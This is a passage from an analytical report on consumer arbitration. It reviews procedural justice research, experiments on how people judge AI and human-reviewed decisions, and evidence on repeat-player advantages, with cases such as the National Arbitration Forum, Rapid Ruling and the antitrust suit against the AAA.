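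Procedure may matter least in the gravest cases. The psychologist Linda Skitka and a colleague found that when people had independent evidence that a defendant was innocent, they thought a conviction was unfair no matter how fair the trial had been. A.F. read the messages that a chatbot sent her son, and probably no procedure, however courteous, would make her accept that the company did nothing wrong. MacCoun is unsure how far this finding extends, because people in ordinary lawsuits presumably also feel strongly about who should win, yet they respond to fair treatment.

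### Fair treatment as a way to quiet people

If voice makes people more content even when it can't change anything, then a company or a court can use it to pacify people it has wronged. MacCoun gives an example from a settlement conference that one of his collaborators attended. The lawyers had agreed on a deal, but the plaintiff's lawyer warned that his client wanted her day in court. The judge put on his robe, took her into an empty courtroom, sat her in the witness chair and let her tell her story, though nothing she said was going to change the deal. She then agreed to the settlement, which may have been a good one.

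An insurance executive once asked MacCoun and another researcher how to make meetings between clients and claims adjusters more formal, so that fewer clients would contest their claims. In a survey of 996 people who had been fired or laid off, how they were treated when they were dismissed was a better predictor of whether they brought a claim than the amount they could expect to win. The survey researchers estimated that honest and respectful treatment would save an employer $13,200 per dismissal. Some of that saving would presumably come from workers with good claims who never made them.

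Arbitration's confidentiality probably makes this worse. Lind and the psychologist Kees van den Bos argue that when people can't judge an outcome directly, they judge it by the procedure. In their experiments, voice had a weaker effect on people who knew what others had received. Dana doesn't know how other customers did against the shop, so a polite and patient process is most of what she has to go on. If the AAA told her that the shop had won 95 of its last 100 cases, the politeness might matter less to her.

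In reply to this worry, Tyler says that his work describes why people defer to authorities and doesn't address whether they should. MacCoun notes that adjusting to a loss one can't change is often healthy, and that people in experiments readily reject procedures that are plainly bad. These replies are reasonable, but they don't help someone who can't tell that a procedure is bad.

MacCoun more usefully proposes checking whether the signs of fairness that people see match how the authority makes its decisions. This should be easier with software, because a human arbitrator can't decide the same case again without remembering what each side said. A provider could take cases in which a party's comment corrected a real error, rerun them without the comment, and count how often the result changes. If it almost never does, the invitation to comment makes the process look fair but has almost no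 effect on decisions.

### When nobody meets the arbitrator

The classic studies looked mostly at hearings, trials and negotiations, and none of those described here tested a case that an arbitrator decided entirely on documents. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Researchers Can Help Courts Understand Whether Litigants Think the Civil Legal System* (2021) notes that the evidence on online court procedures was incomplete even after the pandemic moved many of them online. Any prediction about Dana's case therefore has to rely on what people responded to in other settings.

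Hensler, in *Judging arbitration*, concludes that people who are required to arbitrate judge fairness by how involved they were, whether the arbitrator seemed unbiased and considered the evidence, and whether they were treated with dignity. In a field study of mediation and arbitration, Shapiro and Brett (1993), in *Comparing Three Processes Underlying Judgments of Procedural Justice*, found that the way the third party conducted the procedure was a key influence on how fair people thought it was. Dana sees only some emails from the AAA's staff and then an award, so she can't observe how her arbitrator conducts the case. If she thinks this is a poor procedure, Brockner and Wiesenfeld's review implies that she will judge the arbitration mainly by whether she won.

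She may not mind missing the chance to speak, however. The law professor Donna Shestowsky surveyed 413 litigants in California, Oregon and Utah soon after their cases began, according to RSI's *How Litigants Evaluate the Characteristics of Legal Procedures*. They preferred to have a lawyer speak for them, and they least liked procedures in which they would talk freely with the other side. But they did want to be present when someone resolved the case (Shestowsky 2016), and a documents-only case has no hearing to attend.

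A written process can still show people that someone has considered their case. The AI Arbitrator's summaries, which the parties can correct, would give a customer better evidence of this than an ordinary documents-only case, where she might hear nothing until the award. An AI-assisted process could therefore do better on voice than a human arbitrator working alone from a file, provided people value a machine's attention at all. Trust in the arbitrator's motives is harder to build on paper. Dana can't see the arbitrator's face or manner, so she has to go by who appointed the arbitrator and who pays, and the shop pays most of the fees.

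A paragraph in the award that describes Dana's screenshot and explains why it wasn't enough for her to win would show that the arbitrator read it, and would let her check the reasoning. Telling her at the start what will happen would also help. O'Barr and Conley (1988), in *Lay Expectations of the Civil Justice System*, found that litigants often have mistaken ideas about the procedure, and Dana may well expect somebody to call her.

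Procedural justice theory predicts that losing customers became less willing to accept their awards when the AAA ended the automatic right to a hearing in small cases. The AAA could test this by offering a 20-minute video hearing to a random half of its documents-only claimants and then asking the losers in both groups whether they thought the arbitrator had treated them fairly and whether they accepted the award. At $300 an hour, the arbitrator's time would cost about $100 per hearing. The AAA should also record how often the hearings changed the result, because hearings that only made the losers more content would be the kind of procedure MacCoun warns about.

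## Do people accept decisions made by AI?

Procedural justice researchers mostly studied human decision-makers. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) tested whether the same things matter to people when a machine decides. It used invented cases, including a consumer arbitration much like Dana's.

### A smudge on a camera lens

In the arbitration case, John Smith pays $2,500 for a camera from an online shop called Camerazon and finds what he believes is a smudge on the lens. The shop refuses a refund, and its terms require arbitration. In one of the other two cases, John asks for bail on a drugs charge, and in the other he faces sentencing for a bank robbery during which a teller died of a heart attack. He loses every time, getting no refund, no bail and the longest possible sentence, so the results are useful for judging whether losers accept a decision.

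Each participant read one version of one case, in which a human or an algorithm made the decision, with or without a hearing, and the reasoning was either easy or impossible to follow. At the algorithm's hearings, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words and assessed his credibility and emotions. Easy-to-follow reasoning took the form of a flowchart that showed John how much each factor had counted. Participants rated the procedure's fairness from 1 to 7. The researchers ran the experiment on 1,710 people in September 2020, with a sample that matched the US population, and repeated the bail case with 5,086 people in March 2021. The table shows how much each change moved the average rating.

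| Change to the procedure | 2020, all three cases | 2021, bail only |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm decides instead of a human | −0.466 | −0.578 |
| John gets a hearing | +0.297 | +0.287 |
| John can follow the reasoning | +0.305 | +0.295 |

The published standard errors imply that ratings had a standard deviation of a little under two points. Ratings of humans and algorithms differed by about a quarter of a standard deviation in the first experiment and a third in the second, which isn't a very large gap. Multiplying these differences by the coefficient of 0.47 from the federal arbitration study implies that replacing a human with an AI would lower acceptance by only 0.11 to 0.16 standard deviations, probably much less than losing would.

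In the second experiment, a hearing and a flowchart together added 0.582 points to fairness ratings, almost exactly the gap between the human and the algorithm. People rated an algorithm that offered both about as fair as a human who offered neither, which Chen and colleagues call "algorithmic offsetting". A human who offered both still scored higher than an algorithm that offered both. But in small consumer arbitrations, the human usually offers neither. Dana would normally get no hearing, so an AI that gave her a ten-minute hearing might seem as fair to her as what she gets now.

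The flowchart is harder to copy because it let anyone change a fact and see how the result would change. A language model's written reasons don't allow that, so the experiment doesn't show that they would produce the extra 0.3 points.

People may also dislike arbitration more than they dislike algorithms. In the first experiment, the human arbitrator in the camera case averaged 3.59, while the algorithm averaged 4.22 for denying bail and 4.42 for imposing the maximum sentence. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may see private arbitration as less fair than public courts, although they didn't design the study to test this. Participants may also have sympathised more with a man who bought a faulty camera than with a man who robbed a bank. If distrust of arbitration is the reason, a provider that addresses only how people see its AI will leave the larger problem unsolved.

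### Why people mark the machine down

The vignettes described both the human and the algorithm as highly accurate, but participants still thought the algorithm was less accurate. This belief accounted for 29.3% of the fairness gap in the second experiment. Another 27.3% came from the belief that the algorithm was less thorough, and 12.0% from the belief that it understood John's perspective less well. Only 2.0% came from a sense that John had less of a say. These shares assume that nothing left out of the analysis affects both the beliefs and the fairness ratings, which Chen and colleagues admit they can't verify. If the shares are roughly right, the gap should shrink as people see AI decide cases correctly. That could take a long time in arbitration, where awards are mostly confidential and many disputes have no agreed right answer.

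Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020) offer a reason for these doubts, which they call "algorithmic reductionism", in *When eliminating bias isn't fair*, a paper about decisions on employees. People feel that an algorithm reduces them to what it can count and leaves out their individual circumstances, so they may think a procedure is unfair even if it removes bias. The title of a 2018 paper by Binns and colleagues uses the phrase "reducing a human being to a percentage". Suppose Dana asked the chatbot about returns because she was about to go travelling. An AI arbitrator might correctly treat the trip as irrelevant, but she might still feel that it had handled her claim like any other returns claim. People who expect software to skip part of the story will also expect it to be less thorough and more often wrong, which fits the ratings John's algorithm got.

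This objection may be weaker for a language model than for a scoring formula, because a language model can read Dana's whole account, provided she can tell that it considered what she wrote. In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) tested whether giving reasons makes decisions by public bodies seem fairer, using three scenarios and 4,250 participants. The revised version, *Bridging the Human-AI Fairness Gap*, reports that reasons specific to the person raised perceived fairness more for automated decisions than for human ones, and largely closed the gap between them. Chen and colleagues found no such extra benefit for algorithms, perhaps because their flowchart showed how the decision worked but included little about John.

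ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release about research at University College Dublin, reports that explaining how the AI reaches its decisions raised people's trust in rulings that went against them and made them less inclined to appeal. A provider would welcome this, but it benefits the losing party only if the ruling was right.

### A human who barely looks

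If an AI drafts an award and a human signs it, as in the AAA's tool, most people seem to think the procedure is as fair as one without AI. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 7,651 participants evaluated decisions about sentencing, bail and arbitration. Adding a human who reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say eliminated the gap in perceived fairness between human and AI decisions, even when the human did very little checking. ACLE (2025), a law and economics centre in Amsterdam, describes an earlier version with more than 4,800 observations, in which a human judge reviewed the recommendation either thoroughly or briefly, and a brief review was enough to close the gap.

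The researchers call the danger "human-washing", in which token oversight makes a flawed automated process look legitimate. Participants read how much checking the human had done, and minimal checking still satisfied them. Requiring arbitrators to disclose how many minutes they spent on each AI draft might therefore do little to warn the parties, though it would help regulators and researchers.

In a 2023 study of loan decisions by Yurrita and colleagues, adding a human supervisor had no effect on how fair people thought the decision was. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), who cite the study in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, suggest that people may care more about who decides than about who supervises. If so, people would accept "an arbitrator decides with AI assistance" more readily than "an AI decides under human supervision", even if both described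 the same work.

A human reviewer can also make decisions worse. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) found that having a human in the loop made people more willing to use automated decisions but made those decisions less accurate. Suppose an AI drafts arbitration awards that pick the right winner in 85 of 100 cases, and a human arbitrator reverses ten of them. If the arbitrator chooses those ten no better than at random, about 8.5 of them were right and 1.5 were wrong, so the number of correct awards falls from 85 to 78. At least five of the ten reversed drafts must be wrong to avoid lowering the total. The arbitrator therefore has to be good at spotting mistakes, but earlier evidence suggests that many bad drafts read well.

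Judges may also ignore the AI. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed the evidence on AI tools that advise judges on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and found that the tools had a modest effect or none. This somewhat eases the worry that arbitrators will approve whatever the software produces, but a risk score is much easier to disregard than a finished award that only needs a signature.

### What job seekers would trade

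These experiments mostly held the machine's error rate fixed, so they can't show whether people value an appeal or a human decision only because it catches mistakes. Wang and colleagues varied the error rate separately from these features. In 2026 they showed 1,919 US job seekers eight pairs of hiring systems and asked which system in each pair they would rather face. The systems differed at random in who decided, the share of qualified applicants they wrongly rejected (10%, 20% or 30%), and which protections they offered.

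| Feature of the hiring system | Increase in the chance of choosing it (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| AI screens first and a human decides on the rest, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| A human re-reviews a rejection on request | 15.6 |
| The applicant can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 |
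| The applicant gets a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent auditor checks for bias | 6.8 |

Applicants valued a re-review about as much in a system that wrongly rejected 10% of qualified people as in one that wrongly rejected 30%, and Wang and colleagues could rule out a difference of more than three percentage points in either direction. If applicants valued re-review only as a way to correct mistakes, it should have been worth roughly three times as much at the higher error rate. The value of the option to ask for a human from the start also hardly changed. The value of a human decision, if anything, fell, from 28.5 points at the lowest error rate to 23.9 at the highest.

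Wang and colleagues conclude that applicants probably value these rights partly for their own sake, and that a more accurate system doesn't make up for taking them away. This agrees with the older finding that people like having a say even when it comes too late to affect the decision. They also cite Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), who found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust it, even when the adjustment was too small to improve the result much. On this evidence, letting parties correct the summaries in the AAA's tool would probably make them more willing to accept its awards, even if their corrections had no effect.

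Alternatively, applicants may doubt that a re-review works well in a system that makes many mistakes, or may take the offer as a sign that the system is better than its stated error rate. The researchers didn't say how good the re-review was, and it was free. The appeal suggested earlier for AI arbitration would be a much worse deal, because a customer who loses again pays for the human.

A right to a human re-review is close to the third step of automation, in which the AI decides and a human can rehear the case. Applicants valued it a little over half as much as having a human decide in the first place. The bias audit ranked last, probably because it gives an individual nothing to use. But it is the protection most likely to catch discriminatory screening, which individual applicants can't see.

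*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026), a theoretical article, also argues that accuracy isn't enough, because people want to know what gives the decision-maker the right to decide. Abiri thinks private companies have trouble answering that question. His main example is social media, which gave far more people a chance to speak but left many of them asking why a few companies should set the rules. Companies can adopt fair-looking procedures, such as an appeals board, and still not have an answer. In Dana's case, the right to decide would rest on a box she ticked.

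### Surveys of people who work in arbitration

The American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026) reports on a study by the association and Jus Mundi, a legal research company, which found that arbitration professionals who regularly use AI trust it significantly more than those who don't. People who already trusted AI were probably quicker to start using it, so comparing users with non-users can't show whether experience builds trust, as the title suggests. Both organisations sell AI products to arbitration professionals, so they have an interest in the more encouraging reading.

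Many arbitrators are much less keen. Daily Journal's *Reports of my depth are greatly exaggerated* describes a survey in which 28% of one group of respondents flatly rejected using AI, 17% cited a lack of knowledge or comfort, 15% raised ethical or trust concerns, and 11% said they would soon retire. One of them replied, "I do my own work." The writer then asked 15 arbitrators in Southern California, and 12 said they didn't use AI in their cases. Arbitrators also have a financial interest in avoiding AI, because software that drafts awards could reduce the hours they bill.

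These surveys all asked professionals, who see many cases but don't bear the losses themselves. Parties' choices are better evidence than their lawyers' opinions, and so far parties have shown little interest in the AAA's tool.

### Has opinion shifted as AI spread?

Public attitudes to AI decisions don't seem to have changed much. In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey, cited in the review *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), 42% of Americans found it acceptable to use an algorithm to assess people up for parole, and 56% did not. Kim and Peng (2024) still found a general aversion to AI judges. The fairness gap that Chen and colleagues measured in 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, appeared again in the follow-up experiments.

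Wang and colleagues report that the share of US organisations using AI in human resources rose from 26% in 2024 to 43% in 2025. A 2025 Pew survey found workers more worried than hopeful about AI in the workplace. Nobody seems to have asked the public the same question about AI judges every few years, so a modest shift in opinion could have gone unnoticed.

People are lukewarm about legal AI. In *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026), respondents' average agreement that the benefits of AI in legal mediation outweigh the risks was 3.28 out of 5, while their average rating of AI recommendations as fair, trustworthy and unbiased was 2.92. Some people may therefore use a system they don't think is particularly fair. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern among job seekers, who rated the legitimacy of AI hiring at 2.85 out of 5 and their willingness to apply to employers that use it at 3.24.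 If consumer arbitration moved to AI, the number of claims would be an even weaker sign of acceptance than willingness to use it, because most customers with an arbitration clause have nowhere else to take a sizeable claim.

### From an imagined loss to a real one

The people who rated John's case were judging a procedure that someone else went through, and none of them had lost $2,500. Wang and colleagues cite a review that found people subject to automated decisions react differently from observers. Their own experiment put respondents in the applicant's place, but nobody lost a job. A rejected applicant can also apply elsewhere, and Wang and colleagues say that people who can't still need to be tested. Dana can't take her dispute elsewhere because the award binds her.

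A real loss could widen or narrow the gap. An angry customer may look for any reason to reject the award, and "a computer decided it" is an easy one. Real parties would also hear about mistakes. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in 2015 that people abandon an algorithm once they see it err, so one widely reported bad award could reduce acceptance more than participants' reactions to a supposedly accurate algorithm suggest. But someone who has lost money may care so much about the result that the type of arbitrator hardly matters to them.

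In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026), human sellers argued with a buyer played by an AI. They had an AI mediator, a human mediator or no mediator. The AI mediators helped to calm the dispute and produced better deals. But the human mediators were crowdworkers recruited online, which makes them a weak comparison. A mediator also can't impose a result, and people who like an AI that helps them reach a deal may feel differently about one that rules against them.

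Hardly any of this research involves a dispute with an AI company. Someone who complains that a chatbot gave false information has a particular reason to doubt a decision written by similar software. The scenarios about cameras, bail and job applications don't test that doubt, and it could easily widen the fairness gap.

### Who might prefer an AI arbitrator

The best evidence concerns racial and ethnic minorities in the United States. Kim and Peng found that these groups approved of AI judges more than the majority did. In the experiment that ACLE describes, the gap between human and robot courts was significantly smaller among Black participants than among White ones, though Black participants still rated the human court as fairer. The gap may be smaller because people who expect human judges to be biased lose less when a machine replaces them. In the 2026 follow-up, the human reviewer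 closed the gap completely for White and conservative participants, but only partly for Black liberals. A provider that tested its process on a mostly White sample could easily overestimate how much a human reviewer helps.

People who suspect a human of having an ulterior motive might also prefer an AI. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) compared people's preference for AI in making moral decisions and in checking whether others had complied with moral standards. Preference for AI averaged 46.89 for checking and 34.47 for deciding, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. Participants reasoned that an AI has no ulterior motives, so it wouldn't relax the standards out of self-interest. Dana might trust software to check whether the chatbot had told her 45 days, but want a person to decide whether the shop should have to honour it. She might also trust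 the software less if she knew the shop had chosen it.

The last group is people whose alternative to an AI hearing is worse. Someone with a $1,900 claim may get a human arbitrator who decides from the file without speaking to them, or may not bring the claim at all. Some of these people would probably choose a quick AI hearing, especially with a free appeal to a human. No experiment here gave people that choice with their own money at stake. The AAA could offer it to consumers before writing AI arbitration into a standard clause.

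## Does arbitration favour companies that use it often?

A shop with thousands of customers may go to arbitration many times, while Dana will probably go once. In his 1974 paper *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*, the law professor Marc Galanter divided the parties to lawsuits into "repeat players" and "one-shotters". Repeat players know more about how cases turn out, can call on specialists, and get to know the people who run the system. They can also accept a loss in one case if it helps them in later ones.

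Galanter was writing about courts, so showing that frequent companies also do well in arbitration doesn't prove that arbitration is worse than court. But critics expected these companies to have a larger advantage in arbitration. Because awards are mostly confidential, a company that arbitrates often learns how particular arbitrators rule, while its customers don't. Arbitrators are also paid by the case, and one who wants more work may hesitate to rule against a company that could choose them again. Any advantage that frequent companies have, for these or other reasons, is called the repeat-player effect.

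### What the studies found

Lisa Bingham, who now publishes as Lisa Blomgren Amsler, ran the first well-known test in *Employment Arbitration* (Amsler, 1997). She examined 270 awards from 1993 and 1994 and counted an employer as a repeat player if it appeared more than once. According to *After the Revolution* (Horton and Chandrasekher, 2015), employees won 71% of cases against one-time employers and 16% against repeat players. These percentages aren't adjusted for other differences between the cases.

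She also looked at 203 more cases to see whether results differed when the employer had used the same arbitrator before. Employees won 5 of the 20 cases where the employer had, and 86 of 155 others. The gap is suggestive, but 20 cases is very few. All 20 also involved repeat employers, so the gap might not be due to the arbitrator.

Alexander Colvin's much larger 2011 study covered 1,213 AAA employment awards from 2003 to 2007. Employees won 32% of cases against one-time employers and 17% against repeat players. After controlling for the year and whether the employee had a lawyer, he found that employees' odds of winning were nearly 49% lower against repeat players. Odds are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, so this would reduce a 32% chance to about 19%. The odds were 40% lower when the arbitrator had handled an earlier case involving the employer.

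The best evidence on consumers comes from Horton and Chandrasekher. They used a California law that makes arbitration providers publish basic facts about every consumer case, including cases from other states. They studied 4,839 claims that consumers filed with the AAA between July 2009 and December 2013. Of these, 1,407 ended in an arbitrator's award, and consumers won something in 491 (35%). The winners received $18,721 on average, but the median was $5,145.

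An earlier study by the Searle Civil Justice Institute at Northwestern University found almost no effect in 240 AAA awards from 2007. The table compares the four studies.

| Study | Who brought the claim | Awards compared | Wins against one-time companies | Wins against repeat players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsler | Employees | 270 | 71% | 16% |
| Colvin | Employees | 1,213 | 32% | 17% |
| Searle | Consumers | 240 | 55% | 52% |
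| Horton and Chandrasekher | Consumers | 1,329 | 42% | 31% |

All four studies count a company with two cases as the same kind of repeat player as a company with five hundred. Horton and Chandrasekher also grouped companies by how often they appeared in the AAA's records. They controlled for the size of the claim, the type of hearing, the length of the case, the consumer's lawyer, the year, and how often the company had appeared before the arbitrator. Companies with up to 127 cases did no better than companies with one. Against companies with 128 to 276 cases, a consumer's odds of winning were 79% lower, and against companies with more than 276 they were 94% lower.

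These figures are falls in the odds of winning, although the article describes them as falls in the probability. A consumer with a 42% chance against a one-time company would have about a 13% chance against a company in the 128-to-276 group and about a 4% chance against one in the top group. The 4% is a rough estimate because only three winning consumers in the sample had faced a company in the top group.

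Later studies of employment cases show a similar pattern. Horton and Chandrasekher (2016), in *Employment Arbitration After the Revolution*, examined 5,883 AAA cases, in which employees won 18% of awards. The employers that arbitrated most won more often, but when they lost they paid about as much as others did. Colvin and Mark Gough (2015) studied 2,802 employment awards and found that an employee's odds of winning fell by 0.3% for each additional case the employer had, which compounds to a fall of about 59% over 300 cases.

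### Why a win rate is hard to interpret

Supporters of arbitration have often cited studies in which consumers win about half the time. Ernst & Young, in a study that the American Bankers Association paid for, found that consumers won 53 of 97 awards against lenders, or 55%, and concluded that arbitration was not harming consumers. The Searle researchers found a win rate of 53%. By contrast, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US government agency, found that consumers won 32 of 158 awards against financial companies, or 20%.

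A win rate near 50% is weak evidence of fairness. George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued that both sides usually settle when they can predict the result, which leaves mostly close cases. Each side should then win about half of those, even if the rules strongly favour one of them. A rate far from 50% may mean that one side is better at predicting the result or has more to lose from a public defeat.

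Comparing arbitration with court is difficult for the same reason. Horton and Chandrasekher report that plaintiffs win 55% to 60% of state court trials over injuries, contracts and property, and 85% to 89% of small claims cases. But different people bring different claims to arbitration than to court. Arbitration may discourage people with doubtful claims from filing, which would raise the arbitration win rate, or attract lawyers with weaker claims, which would lower it. Even so, the small claims win rate is high enough to make small claims court a serious option for Dana.

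Consumers can also win and still lose money. In Horton and Chandrasekher's data, 39% of the consumers who reached an award lost money, mainly because of the arbitrator's fees. Only 184 of the 4,839 consumers asked for less than $1,000. Claimants' fees have since fallen. *Arbitration Nation* (Chandrasekher and Horton, 2019) studied 40,775 cases at four providers from 2010 to 2016 and found that most claimants at three of them, including the AAA, paid no arbitration fees.

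### Settlement and the kind of claim

A company can win more often, without any favour from the arbitrator, by settling the claims it expects to lose. Suppose two companies each face 100 claims, half of them strong and half weak, and arbitrators find for the consumer in 80% of strong claims and 20% of weak ones. A company that settles nothing loses 50 of its 100 cases. A company that settles 40 of its strong claims arbitrates only 60 cases and loses 18, or 30%. The arbitrators treated both companies the same, and the second company's customers may well have done better, because 40 of them were paid without having to arbitrate.

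The Searle researchers found signs that arbitration favours companies that use it often. They compared companies that had already told the AAA where to send claims, which suggests previous experience, with companies that hadn't. Consumers won 43% of cases against the experienced companies and 56% against the others, but the experienced companies settled 71% of their cases, compared with 55% for the others.

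That difference in settlement may be large enough to explain the gap. Out of every 100 claims, the less experienced companies took about 45 to an award and lost about 25, while the experienced companies took about 29 to an award and lost about 12. If both groups faced similar claims, settlement would explain the gap if consumers would have won 79% of the extra 16 or so claims that the experienced companies settled. That rate seems plausible, since a company would mostly want to settle claims it was likely to lose. Elizabeth Hill made a related argument in 2003 about employers with in-house complaint programmes, which can resolve good claims before they reach an arbitrator.

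But the argument only works if the claimants whose cases never reached a decision were paid. In Horton and Chandrasekher's sample, 38% of cases settled and consumers withdrew another 30%, and the records don't reliably distinguish people who got a private deal from people who gave up. A low win rate against a company is fairly harmless if its customers mostly settle, but the problem is worse than the rate suggests if they mostly abandon good claims because the company has worn them down.

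The kind of claim probably matters too. The CFPB found that consumers won 7 of 66 awards when they were disputing a debt, but 25 of 92 in other financial cases. Some of the companies that arbitrate most are lenders. The AAA's data don't include the legal claim each consumer made, so Horton and Chandrasekher couldn't control for it. Part of the very large effect they found could be because the companies that arbitrate most tend to face customers whose claims are hardest to win.

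### Experience, size and lawyers

A company might also win because it learns from each case, or because it is large, rich and well advised from the start. Chandrasekher and Horton later tried to separate these explanations using 4,570 AAA consumer awards. If experience were the cause, a company should do better with each extra case. They concluded that any advantage probably comes from characteristics of the companies themselves, according to Public Citizen's *Chanrasekhar & Horton paper examines the source of the repeat player effect*.

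This makes arbitration look somewhat better, because a rich company with good lawyers would have an advantage in court too. The law professor Stephen Ware has argued that the effect in court could be as large or larger, so evidence about arbitration alone settles little. He is right that the comparison is missing. But it hardly matters to Dana whether the shop wins because of its experience or its money, and a large AI company would have the money and the lawyers in its first arbitration.

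Consumers can have experienced lawyers too. Chandrasekher and Horton's study of four providers found that law firms that often represent claimants do well, and that in a variety of settings nothing affected win rates as much as hiring a lawyer with arbitration experience. But in their earlier consumer study, people whose lawyers had appeared more than 179 times had far lower odds of winning than people with no lawyer. Only seven winning consumers in that sample had such a lawyer, so the result could depend on a handful of lawyers with weak cases. The later study deserves more weight because it covers many more cases.

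The advantage that companies gain from using arbitration often may be avoidable. Chandrasekher and Horton propose an "arbitration multiplier", a bonus for lawyers who win in arbitration, to encourage more lawyers to take these cases. Without something like it, few experienced lawyers would want to take a dispute over a $1,900 laptop.

### Who picks the arbitrator

The explanation that worries critics most is that companies get friendlier arbitrators. The economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru tested this in *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers* (2018), using roughly 9,000 disputes between investors and US brokerage firms. These disputes suit the test because virtually all of them have to go to arbitration, and because both sides choose arbitrators from a list that a computer draws at random. They found that some arbitrators consistently favour the industry and others consistently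 favour customers. The industry-friendly ones were 40% more likely to be selected from these random lists.

Companies that use arbitration often have an advantage in choosing arbitrators because they know the names on the list and customers usually don't. Suppose a list has six arbitrators, three who lean towards companies and three who lean towards customers, and each side can strike two. If both sides know who leans which way, each strikes two opponents, and the final choice is equally likely to lean either way. If only the company knows, it strikes two who lean towards customers, leaving one who leans that way and three who lean towards companies. The customer strikes two names at random, which doesn't change the balance on average. The chance of getting a company-friendly arbitrator therefore rises from 50% to 75%.

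Egan and his colleagues also built a model in which arbitrators compete to be selected. Because firms are better informed than consumers when choosing, all the arbitrators come to lean towards the industry, even those who would otherwise be neutral. Limiting both sides' control over the choice could therefore help consumers.

JAMS's rules for AI disputes also let each side strike names from a list. An AI company that regularly arbitrates under them would soon know the people on the list much better than any one claimant could. In consumer cases, however, the AAA appoints the arbitrator itself unless the parties have agreed otherwise. Consumer Finance Monitor, a law-firm blog that takes the industry's side, stresses this and notes that Horton and Chandrasekher counted 1,279 different arbitrators in their data and found no evidence linking the repeat-player effect to biased arbitrators.

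Their data partly support that reading. Consumers won 23% of cases in which the company and the arbitrator had met before and 38% of the others, but the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for how often each company arbitrates. Their employment study also found no effect from repeated meetings, although Colvin's study of earlier cases did find one.

Still, this is a weak test of whether arbitrators want to please companies. An arbitrator who hopes for work from a large company has a reason to favour it the first time they meet as well as the fifth. If every arbitrator leaned slightly towards companies in general, comparing old acquaintances with new ones would show nothing. The public data can't rule that out, though under the AAA's system an arbitrator who wants more cases mainly needs to please the AAA. And the AAA gets its consumer cases because companies write its name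 into their contracts. (Naming an AI model in the contract would go further, since one choice would settle who decides every case.)

### The fall of the National Arbitration Forum

The clearest example of a provider too close to its corporate customers is the National Arbitration Forum, which is unrelated to OpenAI's provider. Many credit-card companies named the Forum in their contracts, and it handled about 214,000 consumer claims in 2006, mostly from companies pursuing unpaid debts. Elizabeth Bartholet, a Harvard law professor who worked as one of its arbitrators, said that after she ruled for a consumer against a credit-card company, she was removed from her other cases involving that company.

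In July 2009 Lori Swanson, Minnesota's attorney general, sued the National Arbitration Forum. She alleged that it presented itself as independent while investors in it also had a stake in a major debt-collection business, and that it had quietly encouraged lenders to name it in their contracts. Within days the Forum settled and agreed to stop handling consumer arbitrations, so no court decided whether the allegations were true.

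Ernst & Young's reassuring 55% figure came from this provider's cases. The study covered only claims that consumers brought against lenders, and found just 226 filings in about four years. The typical consumer at the Forum was a debtor being pursued by a company, so the study left out nearly everyone affected by the later scandal.

New York's attorney general brought a similar case on 8 June 2026, suing Rapid Ruling, an online arbitration platform that handles disputes between small businesses and merchant cash advance companies, which provide cash in return for a share of future revenue. According to Orrick's *New York attorney general alleges arbitration platform ‘secretly collaborated’* (2026), the attorney general alleges that one of these companies drafted and edited the platform's rules, shortening the time businesses had to respond and limiting their access to evidence. The platform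 also allegedly gave arbitrators sample awards that favoured the cash advance companies.

Newsday reports the suit's claim that, as of March 2023, the financier had won almost all of nearly 3,000 arbitrations and the business had failed to appear in more than 97% of them, which leaves fewer than 90 contested cases. The attorney general says that only one business won a contested case in the platform's first three years, and that it won because of a filing error. Rapid Ruling says the allegations are completely false and that it has always been neutral. Law360's *RapidRuling Says NYAG's Fraud Suit Belongs In Federal Court* reports that the company has since moved the case to federal court, arguing that the case raises questions under the Federal Arbitration Act.

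If the allegations are right, most of the advantage would have come from short deadlines and default awards, so the platform did not need biased arbitrators. Online arbitration makes it easy to set such deadlines and issue such awards. The AAA's consumer rules at least require the claimant to prove the case when the other side does not respond.

### The suit against the AAA

The AAA faces a proposed class action, filed in an Arizona federal court in May 2025, that accuses it of illegally monopolising consumer arbitration. The four plaintiffs had contracts that named the AAA as the only place to resolve a dispute. According to Public Citizen's *Consumers’ antitrust and unfair competition suit against AAA to go ahead*, they say the AAA attracts companies with favourable rules and results, biased arbitrators and prices below the market rate. They also say it sustains those prices partly by underpaying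 its arbitrators.

Plaintiffs suing the American Arbitration Association (AAA) allege that it received 94% of consumer arbitrations between 2010 and 2024, and that JAMS received 5%. According to Public Citizen's *Federal court denies AAA’s motion to dismiss claim*, they also allege that consumers get a favourable result in 27% of AAA arbitrations and 40% of those at JAMS. They say consumers in West Virginia lost 89% of the time. Transnational Dispute Management's *Stephens v American Arbitration Association Incorporated* (2025) reproduces their claim that arbitrators there awarded consumers a total of $5,915 in cases consumers had filed, and awarded businesses $60,840.

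On 31 March 2026 Judge John Tuchi refused to dismiss the case. He found that the plaintiffs had adequately alleged monopoly power and unfairness, and he rejected the AAA's argument that arbitrators' legal immunity protects it. At this stage a judge asks only whether the allegations, if true, would support a claim, so the ruling doesn't mean the AAA's arbitrators are biased.

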